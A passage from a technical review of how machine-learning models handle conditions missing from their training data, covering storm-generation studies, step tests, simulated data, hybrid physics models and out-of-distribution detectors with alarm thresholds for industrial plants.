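This is consistent with Sun's result because the two studies withheld different data. Chalumeau and colleagues tested the models on years that were absent from training, but did not remove strong storms from the training years. In the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 5 strength was present about 5% of the time. The test storms were new, but the training data included similar ones. Most of the success was also in predicting paths, which even Sun's networks trained without strong cyclones could do. Large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's path, and these winds are not rare.

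Record-breaking weather comes closer to testing how models perform outside their training data. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which physics-based models did better than AI models on such events. Finding out whether the newer models have overcome the weakness Sun found would require retraining them without the strongest cyclones.

### Generating storms beyond the training limit

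Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) claim more success with extremes in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They built StormGen, a model that generates many possible continuations of a storm from its first hours of rain, to give flood engineers more storms to plan for than a short record contains. They trained it on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, produced by a system that combines observations with a weather model.

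To test StormGen on extremes, the researchers set a boundary beyond which lay the most severe combinations of duration and peak rainfall. They removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall.

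StormGen had an easier task than Sun's networks. FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme, whereas StormGen received an instruction to produce an extreme storm, though not that storm's duration or peak. Its success shows that it can generate storms of the withheld kind on request, but not that it can predict when one is coming. It would help to give StormGen the first hours of a mild storm with the same instruction and count how often its continuations match a withheld storm equally well. If they matched about as often, the 34% would mostly reflect the instruction.

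It is also unclear how far beyond the training data the withheld storms were. The boundary applied to combinations of duration and peak rainfall, so a storm can lie beyond it even if the training data contain other storms that lasted as long and others that rained as hard. StormGen may therefore have combined familiar values in a new way, which is closer to Sun's single-basin result than to a forecast of storms stronger than any in training.

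For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain and generated 64 continuations that lasted from 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record. The median rainfall over the next 24 hours in two river catchments north of central Houston was 268 mm, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data, although the reference value was within the range of the continuations. The researchers acknowledge that StormGen tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet, and that its output needs correction before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur.

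The paper also reports a calculation that used altered versions of real storms in place of StormGen's output. Adding them to a short record of 12 real storms raised the share of later flood patterns with a close match from 72% to 97%. The improvement is therefore not evidence about StormGen.

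## Filling the gaps with new data, simulation and physical laws

The most direct way to fill a gap in the training data is to run the equipment in the missing condition and record what happens. If that is too expensive or too dangerous, an engineer can simulate the condition, build known physics into the model, or use data from other equipment. Each alternative relies on an assumption that measuring the missing condition would have tested.

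### Planned measurements

In a step test, an engineer changes one input by a fixed amount, holds it there and records the response. One step can answer a question that years of ordinary records leave open. Take the steam heater that warms oil by 10 °C for each tonne of steam an hour, while a controller keeps the outlet at 80 °C. Suppose an engineer fits the model

outlet = a + b × inlet + c × steam

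In every record, steam = (80 − inlet)/10, so the model fits perfectly whenever b = c/10 and a = 80 − 8c. The true values are a = 0, b = 1 and c = 10, but a model with c = 0, in which steam has no effect, fits just as well. The engineer then switches the controller to manual and supplies 4 tonnes of steam an hour, instead of the usual 3, to oil arriving at 50 °C. Every model that fits the records predicts an outlet temperature of 80 + c. The outlet reaches 90 °C, so c = 10, which gives a = 0 and b = 1.

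The test also leaves the oil 10 °C above its target. A smaller step does less harm, but its effect is harder to distinguish from sensor noise. If each reading has a random error of 0.5 °C, a single reading after a step of 1 tonne gives c with a standard error of 0.5. A step of 0.1 tonnes needs 100 independent readings for the same precision.

A designed experiment that varies several inputs can reveal whether they influence each other's effects. In the cooling system that had run at high load only in winter, the interaction between load and water temperature is

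y(high, warm) − y(high, cold) − y(low, warm) + y(low, cold)

where y is the output at each combination. The records already contain three of the four terms, so a single run at high load in summer would supply the missing one.

Testing every combination of high and low settings takes 2ᵏ runs for k inputs, which is 8 runs for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) puts the cost of growing mammalian cells in a single 250 ml vessel at several hundred dollars. At $300 a run, 1,024 runs would cost about $307,000. Engineers usually run only a chosen fraction of the combinations, assuming that interactions among three or more inputs are negligible.

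Plant operators resist such tests because the tests disturb production. According to Nazemzadeh, Loyola-Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid modelling of heat transfer systems*, production targets, safety limits and regulations keep process plants close to their set points. Laboratories have more freedom, but their results may not hold at full scale. *Data-Efficient Upscaling and Optimal Control of Fed-Batch Bioprocesses* (2026) notes that scaling up a process from laboratory to manufacturing takes extensive, costly trials. A cheaper option is to take extra samples for laboratory analysis whenever the plant happens to enter an unusual condition.

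Researchers can also stage faults on a test rig. *FactoryBench* (2026), a collection of test questions about robot sensor data, draws on 6,509 recordings of two robot arms with deliberate faults. To create the faults, the researchers sanded screw threads, chalked a peg to increase its friction, and stood a robot's base on eight layers of towels. They acknowledge that these faults were sudden and occurred one at a time, while faults in production are typically gradual and combined with others. A classifier trained only on such recordings would therefore still lack examples of typical production faults.

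### Choosing the next condition

When a plant allows only a few test runs, the most useful ones are in conditions where the plant will operate for many hours, where a wrong model output would be costly, and where the result could change the model most. To find where a result could change the model most, an engineer can compare several models that fit the existing data about equally well and look for conditions where their predictions differ.

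In the example of the nine small dogs, measuring a 12 kg dog would hardly help to choose between the two models. The straight line predicts 469 kcal a day and the power law 451, a difference of 4%, and individual dogs vary by more than that. At 70 kg the predictions differ by 759 kcal a day, so measuring a few Great Danes would rule out at least one of the models.

One automatic rule is to measure where a Gaussian process's uncertainty interval is widest. But the interval has a maximum width, so with a length scale of 5 kg, the uncertainty is practically the same for dogs of 40 kg and 70 kg, and the rule doesn't determine which to measure. Engineers can use the production plan to decide in such cases.

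Assuming a simple form too early can also lead to a poor choice of runs. If the relation is a straight line, the most informative runs are at the two ends of the range. But runs at only two points cannot reveal a curve, so the engineer should add a few in the middle. At least one of the new runs should also be kept out of training, to check whether the new data have fixed the problem.

### Making a new site look like the old one

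In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues at Amazon (2026) instead tried to make images from new sites resemble the ones they already had. They worked on lifts that carry goods between floors on forks, and wanted to detect forks with misaligned prongs using a system trained only on laboratory images, so that nobody would have to label new images at each warehouse. The system was experimental and not in production.

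The researchers chose a frontal camera view that showed one fork at a time against the wall of the lift. A trigger fired the camera as each fork passed through a marked area, so forks appeared in similar positions at every site. A detection model located the parts of the prongs, and fixed rules then checked their spacing. The researchers trained three detection models on 5,866 laboratory images, tested them on 1,467 others, and then tried them on 1,089 images of 20 forks at a working warehouse, Facility B. The laboratory score below is mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and locates objects.

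| Detection model | Laboratory score | False alarm rate at Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 6.6% |

The models' laboratory scores were so similar that the researchers expected them to detect faulty forks about equally well. Instead, one model raised an alarm on nearly every image at Facility B, which showed that matching the images was not enough by itself.

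The study does not show that any of the models can detect a misaligned prong at a new site. For each model, the reported accuracy and false alarm rate add up to 100%. This implies that the test images contained no faulty forks, so a system that never raised an alarm would have achieved 100% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues propose flagging a fork only after two alarms, and expect this to eliminate false alarms. They have not tested the idea, because the system cannot yet tell one fork from another. Their figures make that result doubtful, since the average fork had about four false alarms in 54 images. Requiring two alarms in a row would work better. If errors were independent, Grounding DINO would raise two false alarms in a row about 0.4% of the time, but repeated errors on the same fork probably have the same cause.

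The approach also depends on where a camera will fit. One lift at Facility B was too high for a camera on the floor. The researchers positioned the camera like the security cameras instead, but two forks then appeared in each picture and the system needed extra rules. At Facility A, existing wires ruled out a camera near the floor, and a fisheye camera could not see some of the prongs. The background there also varied so much that the researchers estimated they would need more than 100,000 training images.

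### Simulated data

A simulator can produce records of conditions that operators cannot or will not run in the plant. DuPont, for example, simulates rare batches. A model trained on such records learns the simulator's errors along with its physics. Let y(x) be the true output in condition x and s(x) the simulated one. If all the training records for that condition are simulated, a model that fits them well predicts s(x), and its error is s(x) − y(x), however many simulated records are added.

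Simulated records can also outweigh real ones. Suppose the true moisture of a powder is 4.5%, the simulator gives 4.0%, and the training data for one condition contain 50 real records and 950 simulated ones. Minimizing squared error on these records gives their average, 4.025%, so the real measurements have almost no effect. An engineer can give the real records more weight, train on simulated data first and then adjust the model with real data, or train a second model to predict the difference between simulation and measurement. All three methods need some real records from the condition, or from one similar enough to have the same simulation error.

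FactoryBench measured a simulator's errors by replaying 1,155 recorded cycles of a robot arm moving objects. On average, the simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by 3.65 degrees and the tool's position by 13 mm. That position error may be acceptable for dropping a box into a bin, but not for pushing a peg into a hole. The median error in the tool's orientation was 2,605 milliradians, or about 149 degrees. Six joint errors of about 4 degrees each could hardly add up to that, so the simulator and the robot may have defined orientation differently. A model trained on both simulated and real data would learn from this mismatch too.

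Simulated runs should cover the conditions in which the plant will use the model. Sansana and Rendall choose the runs with a Sobol design, which spreads points evenly over the operating range of the target process. They also consider how much information to carry over from each source, because data from a process that is too different can make the new model worse, a problem known as negative transfer.

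### Generated records of vacuum pumping

A study at the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholms shows what generated data can add when they stay within the range of the real data. Electroslag remelting, a way of refining steel, needs a near-vacuum above the molten material. Pumping out the chamber takes about 20 minutes and happens about once a working day. In *Testing of Machine Learning Models with Limited Samples*, Chatterjee, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) used the first minute of pumping to predict the lowest pressure, a prediction that could reveal a leak or a failing pump early.

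The researchers had records of 203 pumping events from one furnace, M. They used the approximate relation

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−S × t/V)

where P₀ is the starting pressure, S the pumping speed, V the volume of the chamber and t the time. From the real events they extracted 40 distinct patterns of pumping speed. To generate a new event, they mixed these patterns with random weights that were never negative and added up to 1, then drew a starting pressure and a duration from within the limits of the real data. They repeated this 100,000 times.

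They trained three kinds of model on either the real or the generated events, and tested them on furnace M and on 107 real events from a second furnace, S, which has the same volume and specifications as M. The table gives the average error in millibars.

| Model | M, trained on real events | M, trained on generated events | S, trained on real events | S, trained on generated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
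| Ensemble of decision trees | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 1.72 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 1.29 |
| Gaussian process | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

Generated data reduced the average error of all three models on furnace S. The results for furnace M were mixed and are harder to compare because the test sets differed. The researchers tested the models trained on real events on a withheld fifth of those events, but tested the others on all 203, including the events that had supplied the pumping patterns.

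The largest errors on furnace S hardly improved. They were between about 20 and 25 millibars for all six models, and none captured events whose lowest pressure was far from the training average. This is probably because the generated events were mixtures of the original patterns, with weights that add up to 1. Such a mixture always lies inside the convex hull of the originals, so the new events could fill in the region the records already covered but could not include a pump slower than any in the records.

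### Serial and parallel hybrid models

A hybrid model combines physical equations with a part learned from data. In a parallel hybrid, the physical model g makes a complete prediction and the learned part f adds a correction:

y = g(x) + f(x)

The engineer trains f on the differences between the measurements and g. In a serial hybrid, one part supplies an input to the other. For instance, the learned part may estimate a quantity k that nobody can measure directly, such as a reaction rate, and the physical equation then calculates the output:

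y = g(x, k(x))

Schweidtmann and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system that has three inputs. A purely learned model y = f(x₁, x₂, x₃) needs 2³ = 8 experiments to find the main effects and interactions. If theory gives the effect of x₃, the model becomes

y = x₃/(x₃ + p) × f(x₁, x₂)

and four experiments are enough to learn f. This assumes that p is known. If it is not, there are five unknowns, and the engineer needs at least a fifth run at a different x₃. The model can then predict for values of x₃ outside the data, but only as long as the same mechanism governs the process. It has no such advantage for x₁ and x₂.

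An engineer can also use physics to combine inputs before they reach the learned model. For example, they could calculate the Reynolds number (density × velocity × diameter / viscosity) and give the model that number instead of the four quantities. The model can then handle a new velocity if a change in viscosity keeps the Reynolds number within its recorded range. If the Reynolds number leaves that range, the model has to extrapolate.

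Which form extrapolates better depends on how the physical equation is wrong. Suppose an engineer expects a fan to draw 100 kW at full speed and models its power with the cube law, g = 100 × speed³. The records cover 40% to 60% speed, and the learned part is a decision tree, whose output stays constant beyond the data. In one case, the real fan draws 20% more power than the formula predicts at every speed, and in the other, it draws 5 kW more.

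| Estimate at full speed (kW) | Fan draws 20% more | Fan draws 5 kW more |
|---|---|---|
| True power | 120 | 105 |
| Decision tree alone | 26 | 27 |
| Cube law alone | 100 | 100 |
| Parallel hybrid, with a learned addition | 104 | 105 |
| Serial hybrid, with a learned multiplier | 120 | 123 |

In the first case, the correction at 60% speed is 4.3 kW. The parallel hybrid adds the same amount at full speed, where it should add 20 kW. In the second case, the multiplier at 60% speed is 26.6/21.6 = 1.23, and applying it at full speed overestimates the power by 17%. The serial hybrid is then less accurate than the cube law alone. Both hybrids are far more accurate than the tree, but only because the cube law still holds at full speed. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that an error in the assumed physics biases the whole model.

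A physical law can also enter through training. The engineer adds a penalty for breaking the law, so that training minimises

error on the data + λ × violation of the physical law

The penalty can apply to conditions without measurements, because calculating the violation may not require a known output. The factor λ sets the weight of the penalty. If it is too small, the model's predictions may violate the law, and if it is too large, they may fit the measurements poorly. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that add physical knowledge to models of equipment faults and wear. It finds that researchers usually fix such weights in advance or tune them by trial and error.

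### How well hybrids extrapolate

Nazemzadeh and colleagues compared hybrid models with the physics-based and machine-learning components they combine. They used 5,708 laboratory measurements to predict how readily heat passes from a condensing fluid to a tube with fine internal fins, a problem in heat-exchanger design. Within the range of the training data, the hybrids were about 60% more accurate than the physics-based model and 25% more accurate than machine learning alone. Outside that range, they were about 27% and 50% more accurate, respectively.

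If these percentages are reductions in error, the errors compare as follows, with the physics-based model set to 100 in each column.

| Model | Within the training range | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 100 | 100 |
| Machine learning | 53 | 146 |
| Hybrid | 40 | 73 |

Machine learning was more accurate than the physics-based model within the range of the training data and less accurate outside it. An ordinary test on randomly chosen records would have favored the wrong model for extrapolation. The framework applies only to systems in a steady state, so the result does not cover equipment start-up or other changes over time. Several of the researchers work for a company, Hexxcell, so independent replication would be useful.

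Results from a simulated biodiesel plant also favour hybrids but leave open which form is better. In *Hybrid Modeling for Extrapolation and Transfer Learning in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Sansana, Rendall and colleagues (2023) found that hybrids outperformed a simplified physical model and learned models such as random forests and neural networks. They preferred the serial form for extrapolation. *Hybrid Modeling for Managing Process Changes in Chemical Processing Industries*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, favours the parallel form. The abstract of the journal version, *Hybrid modeling for improved extrapolation and transfer learning* (Sansana, Rendall and colleagues, 2024), reports that hybrids did best but does not name a better form. As the fan example shows, the ranking can change with the kind of error in the physical model. A simulated plant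 is also a favourable setting for hybrids because, unlike real equipment, it follows known equations exactly.

Braun and colleagues object more broadly to studies that train on simulated data, which often report that physics helps a model generalise. Some of the improvement comes from wider coverage, because the simulation usually includes more operating conditions than the real data. Suppose a plain dryer model has data from 50 to 80 tonnes an hour, and a physics-informed model also has simulated data up to 100. If the physics-informed model does better at 95, it has not extrapolated, because it had data there. The simulation is still useful to the plant, but the physics-informed model may fail at 110 tonnes an hour, where it has no data, as the plain model did at 95.

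The objection also applies, though less strongly, to the heat-transfer comparison. Researchers fitted the physics-based formulas for condensation to thousands of earlier measurements, which may have included conditions missing from the machine learning model's training data. Part of the hybrid's advantage could therefore come from the older data that the formula summarises.

The review found that most evidence of generalisation comes from conditions within the range of the training data. Studies almost never directly tested conditions, environments or equipment that were truly new. Only a minority compared a model with an identical one that lacked the physics. Most used simpler models for comparison, so the improvements they reported may come partly from larger networks or more careful tuning. Braun and colleagues accept that adding physics consistently improves accuracy, but consider it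 largely unproven that it helps models generalise to new conditions.

### Reweighting the existing records

Reweighting changes how much each existing record counts, so it is cheap but adds no information. Under covariate shift, the expected error in use can be written in terms of the training distribution:

∫ L(x) p_use(x) dx = ∫ L(x) × [p_use(x)/p_train(x)] × p_train(x) dx

Here L(x) is the model's expected error at input x, and the ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. The equation does not hold if the plant will run the dryer at 95 tonnes an hour, because p_train is zero there and the weight is undefined.

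Reweighting the records can make an error estimate worse when they lack some operating conditions. For example, a fault classifier that errs on 2% of cases in recorded conditions and 40% in missing ones has a true error rate of 9.6% if the plant spends 20% of its time in the missing ones. If the recorded conditions keep their relative proportions, each record gets a weight of 0.8, and the weighted estimate is 0.8 × 2% = 1.6%, which is further from the true rate than the unweighted 2%. The average weight should be 1, and the shortfall of 0.2 is the share of use in the missing conditions. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 hides this shortfall.

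Where the data are sparse but not absent, reweighting works but reduces precision. The number of equally weighted records that a weighted set is equivalent to is commonly estimated as (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). If high load makes up 10% of 1,000 records but 90% of use, weighting the records to match use leaves the equivalent of about 123. Collecting more high-load records would help much more than refining the weights.

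### What unlabelled data can add

Domain adaptation needs unlabelled data, which are often easy to get. A company that installs a fault classifier on a new motor has vibration signals from the first day, though nobody yet knows which ones indicate faults. The company can use these signals to detect that the new motor is outside the training data and to correct simple differences between sensors. If the new sensor reads 50% higher than the old ones for the same vibration, dividing each motor's readings by that motor's average removes the difference.

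But the same correction fails if the new motor vibrates 50% more because it is worn. Dividing by the average then removes the sign of wear, and the model classifies the worn motor as healthy. The engineer cannot distinguish the two cases from the signals alone, and needs a few labels or other evidence, such as a calibration of the sensor.

More elaborate methods train a network to find features whose distribution is the same in the old and new conditions. They have the same weakness. If 5% of the old signals and 30% of the new ones come from faulty machines, making the distributions match forces some faulty signals to resemble healthy ones. These methods also can't be used before a condition first occurs, because there are no unlabelled data from it yet. Liu and colleagues say they changed how they collected images partly because such methods need data from the new site.

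A few labels from the new condition can help much more. In the BREEDS experiment, retraining only the last layer on the new subtypes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Data from several related processes may reduce the number of labels needed. Researchers at the National University of Singapore (NUS) developed a method that models a new chemical process by estimating how useful each earlier process is and combining the most relevant parts. If none of the earlier processes is similar to the new one, there may be little useful to combine.

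### Broad pretraining

Broad pretraining may happen to cover conditions that the plant's own records omit. In the warehouse study, Grounding DINO had the fewest false alarms at Facility B, possibly because it is normally pretrained on a large collection of images paired with text. Liu and colleagues instead credit its transformer design, which other research has found to be more robust. The three models differed in both design and pretraining, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

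FactoryBench tests pretrained models on robot sensor data. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, received the readings as text and answered questions without training on the task. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the best model scored 11.8% on questions about what the robot was doing and 14.6% on questions about faults and other events. The questions were answerable, since a robotics expert using analysis software scored 96% and 98% on these two kinds of question in a sample of 60, compared with 71% and 66% for the best model. These sample scores are not corrected for guessing.

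The researchers also tried two models pretrained to forecast time series, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5. On questions about future sensor values, they scored between 47% and 56% after correction for guessing. Before correction, their scores fell from about 78% for forecasts one time step ahead to about 54% for forecasts ten steps ahead. Only 3 of the 21 question types suited a forecasting model, and none of those involved diagnosing a fault.

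The researchers describe the benchmark as a measure of in-distribution fault recognition. It does not measure how pretrained models cope with unseen machines, because the researchers did not train on some robots and withhold others, which leaves no score on familiar machines for comparison. Two of the three data sets were already public, so they may have been in the language models' pretraining data. For the language models tested, general pretraining was not enough to replace training on machine data, although newer models may do better.

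The researchers also tested what pretraining had contributed. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal numbers of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as it processed the sensor readings. The classifier distinguished faulty from healthy recordings 83% of the time. A classifier fitted to basic statistics of the signals did equally well, and one fitted to an untrained network of the same design reached 84%. When the task was to identify which of six faults was present, accuracy was 49% with the pretrained network and 52% with the untrained one, a difference within the margin of error. Pretraining on text therefore made no measurable improvement on either task, at least in this one small model.

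An engineer could test whether pretraining helps with an unseen machine by training a pretrained model and an untrained model of the same design on records from the same three machines, then comparing their results on a fourth. The fourth machine's records would have to be unpublished, so that the pretraining data could not have included them.

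## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the model runs

Even after engineers have filled the gaps they know about in the training data, a plant will sometimes run in a condition that nobody anticipated. An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the model, scores how much each new input differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can compute this score with the same distance measures that compare a production plan with the records. Other scores work better with hundreds of correlated sensors, or use the model's own outputs.

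### Scores based on sensor readings

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of readings varies most. The engineer standardises readings taken from d sensors during normal running and keeps only the k directions with the largest variance. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a comparison of detectors, notes that process engineers had established the method by the early 1990s and that plants still use it.

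Let P be the d × k matrix of the directions kept, and λᵢ the variance along direction i. A new set of readings x has the coordinates t = Pᵀx along these directions and the reconstruction x̂ = Pt. Two scores follow:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

Hotelling's T² measures how far the readings have moved along the directions in which they usually vary, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far they depart from those directions.

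For the motor whose load and current have a correlation of 0.9, the first direction is load and current rising together, with a variance of 1.9. The engineer drops the second, which has a variance of 0.1. If the readings are normally distributed, 99% of them have a T² below 6.6, and 99% have an SPE below 0.66.

| Load and current, in standard deviations from average | T² | SPE | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
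| Both 2 above | 4.2 | 0 | None |
| Both 4 above | 16.8 | 0 | T² |
| Load 2 above, current 2 below | 0 | 8 | SPE |

T² detects a motor running far above its usual load but misses a current that is out of proportion to the load. SPE does the reverse, so engineers use the two together. Like Mahalanobis distance, both miss inputs that fall in a gap in the middle of the data. With hundreds of sensors, many directions have almost no variance. Mahalanobis distance divides by these tiny variances, so a little sensor noise can dominate it, while SPE adds up the deviations without dividing by the variances.

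An autoencoder does the same for curved relations. It compresses the input with an encoder E and rebuilds it with a decoder D, and the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − D(E(x))‖². A single straight direction cannot fit the curve of a fan's power against its speed, so even healthy readings have a substantial SPE and the limit has to be loose. An autoencoder can learn the curve, so it can catch smaller departures from it, such as the change in power when someone closes a damper. But it may also accurately rebuild inputs unlike those in its training data. For example, a blank picture from a camera whose lamp has failed is easy to rebuild, so its error may be lower than that of a picture of an ordinary part.

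### Scores based on the model's outputs

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the records. For M models with outputs f₁(x) to f_M(x) and average output f̄(x), the score is the standard deviation of the outputs:

s(x) = √{(1/M) × [(f₁(x) − f̄(x))² + … + (f_M(x) − f̄(x))²]}

Suppose five neural networks fit the nine small dogs and all give 394 kcal at 10 kg, but above that weight their estimates rise by 27, 29, 30, 31 and 33 kcal per kilogram. Their estimates for a 70 kg Great Dane run from 2,014 to 2,374 kcal, with a standard deviation of 120. That spread is large enough to flag the dog as unfamiliar, but it understates the error. The average estimate is 2,194 kcal, and the true value of 1,694 is more than four standard deviations below it.

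A random forest is also an ensemble, but its disagreement score does not flag the Great Dane as unfamiliar, because each tree gives a 70 kg dog the same estimate as a 10 kg dog.

A Gaussian process calculates its own variance:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x, x) is the variance without any data, k lists the similarities between the new input and the training records, K contains the similarities among those records, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. With one noise-free record at distance r and a length scale ℓ, this reduces to k(x, x) × (1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)).

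The dryer's planned feed rate of 95 tonnes an hour is 15 above the highest on record. Based on that record alone, the standard deviation reaches 95% of its maximum if the length scale ℓ is 10 tonnes an hour, which is a clear signal, but only 29% if ℓ is 50. Software often sets a separate length scale for each input. If a reactor has always run at 180 °C, the records give no basis for setting the one for temperature. If the software picks a long one, a set point of 190 °C hardly raises the variance, and the detector misses it.

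For a classifier, the simplest score is its confidence, the highest of the class probabilities p₁ to p_K. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20 scores for classifiers. Two common ones are entropy and energy. The entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The energy is −log(e^g₁ + … + e^g_K), where g₁ to g_K are the class scores before conversion to probabilities.

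Checking for low confidence catches a new bearing fault that looks about equally like an inner-ring fault and an outer-ring fault. It misses the larger motor that vibrates at 9 mm/s, because a classifier can be most confident far from its training data. Checking energy catches some inputs that confidence misses. Class scores of 10 and 8 give the same confidence as scores of 3 and 1, 0.88, but the energies are −10.1 and −3.1. The second input's higher energy can show that it matches no learned pattern strongly. The energy check also misses the larger motor, whose large class score gives it a low energy.

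A model's confidence can be far from its accuracy on industrial data. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026), one classifier was right only 37% of the time at one stage of a test on voltage faults. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.545, so its average confidence was about 92% if it was overconfident throughout. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) compared networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty, using only the CWRU bearing recordings, and found that sensor noise affected how well they detected unfamiliar inputs.

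### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval with a guaranteed success rate. The engineer keeps n records out of training, applies the finished model f to them and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a success rate of 90%, the interval's half-width q is the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 records, that is the 90th error. The interval for a new input x is f(x) ± q.

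The guarantee requires the n records and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The argument makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its intervals will be wide.

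The 90% is an average over all inputs. If 95% of cases come from common conditions where the intervals contain the true value 93% of the time, and 5% come from a rare condition where they contain it only 33% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

When the data shift, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old records, and its error can be larger than any of theirs. The straight-line dog estimator is off by at most 8.6 kcal between 2 and 10 kg. The widest interval that small dogs can give for the Great Dane is therefore 2,445 to 2,462 kcal, but the true value is 1,694. A weighted version of the method can correct for covariate shift if the engineer knows the ratio p_use(x)/p_train(x). In a coverage gap that ratio is infinite, so the only interval the weighted method can guarantee is infinitely wide.

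Engineers can also use the ranking argument to set a detector's threshold. They compare a new score s with the scores of n familiar records:

p = (1 + number of familiar scores at or above s)/(n + 1)

Raising an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less keeps the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs at or below 1%, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs.

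### Alarm thresholds

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 14 false alarms a day if a detector scores one reading a minute, because it makes 1,440 decisions a day. Blakely calculates that a detector scoring every 30 seconds would produce roughly 29 false alarms a day at 1% and three at 0.1%.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar, then 100,000 inputs include 100 unfamiliar ones, and a detector that catches 90% of them raises 90 correct alarms.

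| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The table's lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer unfamiliar inputs as well. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells operators of critical infrastructure to make this comparison between false positives and the base rate of true ones. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries.

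A detector whose alarms are mostly false can be worth having if checking them is cheap. Suppose a missed unfamiliar input costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $50 of an operator's time. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, having no detector costs $500,000. The detector with a 5% false-alarm rate costs about $300,000, and a stricter one that catches 60% of unfamiliar inputs with a 0.1% false-alarm rate costs about $205,000. If each false alarm instead stops a line at a cost of $500, the first detector costs about $2.5 million, far more than having none, and the stricter one costs about $250,000. The engineer therefore has to choose the threshold and the response to an alarm together.

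Engineers often reduce false alarms by waiting until several scores in a row exceed the threshold. This helps less in a plant than it would if successive scores were independent, because plant readings change slowly. Suppose that the model scores one input a minute, that 1% of scores on familiar inputs exceed the threshold, and that a score above the threshold has a 90% chance of still being there a minute later. The 14 false minutes a day then come in one or two episodes of about ten minutes each, and requiring three high scores in a row still produces more than one false alarm a day. If the scores were independent, it would produce about one every two years. The requirement also delays every correct alarm by two minutes. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures a detector by this delay as well as by its false-alarm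 rate, and both measures are just as useful for a plant.

### How detectors perform on real plants

Researchers have tested most detectors for chemical processes on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes the simulated data as considerably better behaved than data from real processes. To measure the difference this makes, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, trained and tested 30 detectors, 26 of which used deep learning, on data from a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant ran on water, on a mixture of butanol and water, and on a fuel additive, and the anomalies included clogging, overheating, faulty instruments and operating errors. The data come from *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025), a collection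 that also includes labelled records from a running BASF process.

The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where the best single result was 0.718. No detector was best on all three processes. Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to faults that develop gradually, sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation, and controllers that hide faults by compensating for them. They also cite a study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on the simulator, which suggests the simulated faults are too easy to find.

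The average detector's F1 of 0.532 is only slightly higher than the score of a detector that raises an alarm all the time. Anomalies made up 25%, 41% and 36% of the test data for the three processes, so a constant alarm would have a recall of 1, a precision equal to those shares, and an average F1 of about 0.50. The comparison is approximate because the researchers calculated F1 from overlapping stretches of time instead of single readings. In a plant where anomalies are far rarer, precision, and therefore F1, would be lower at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

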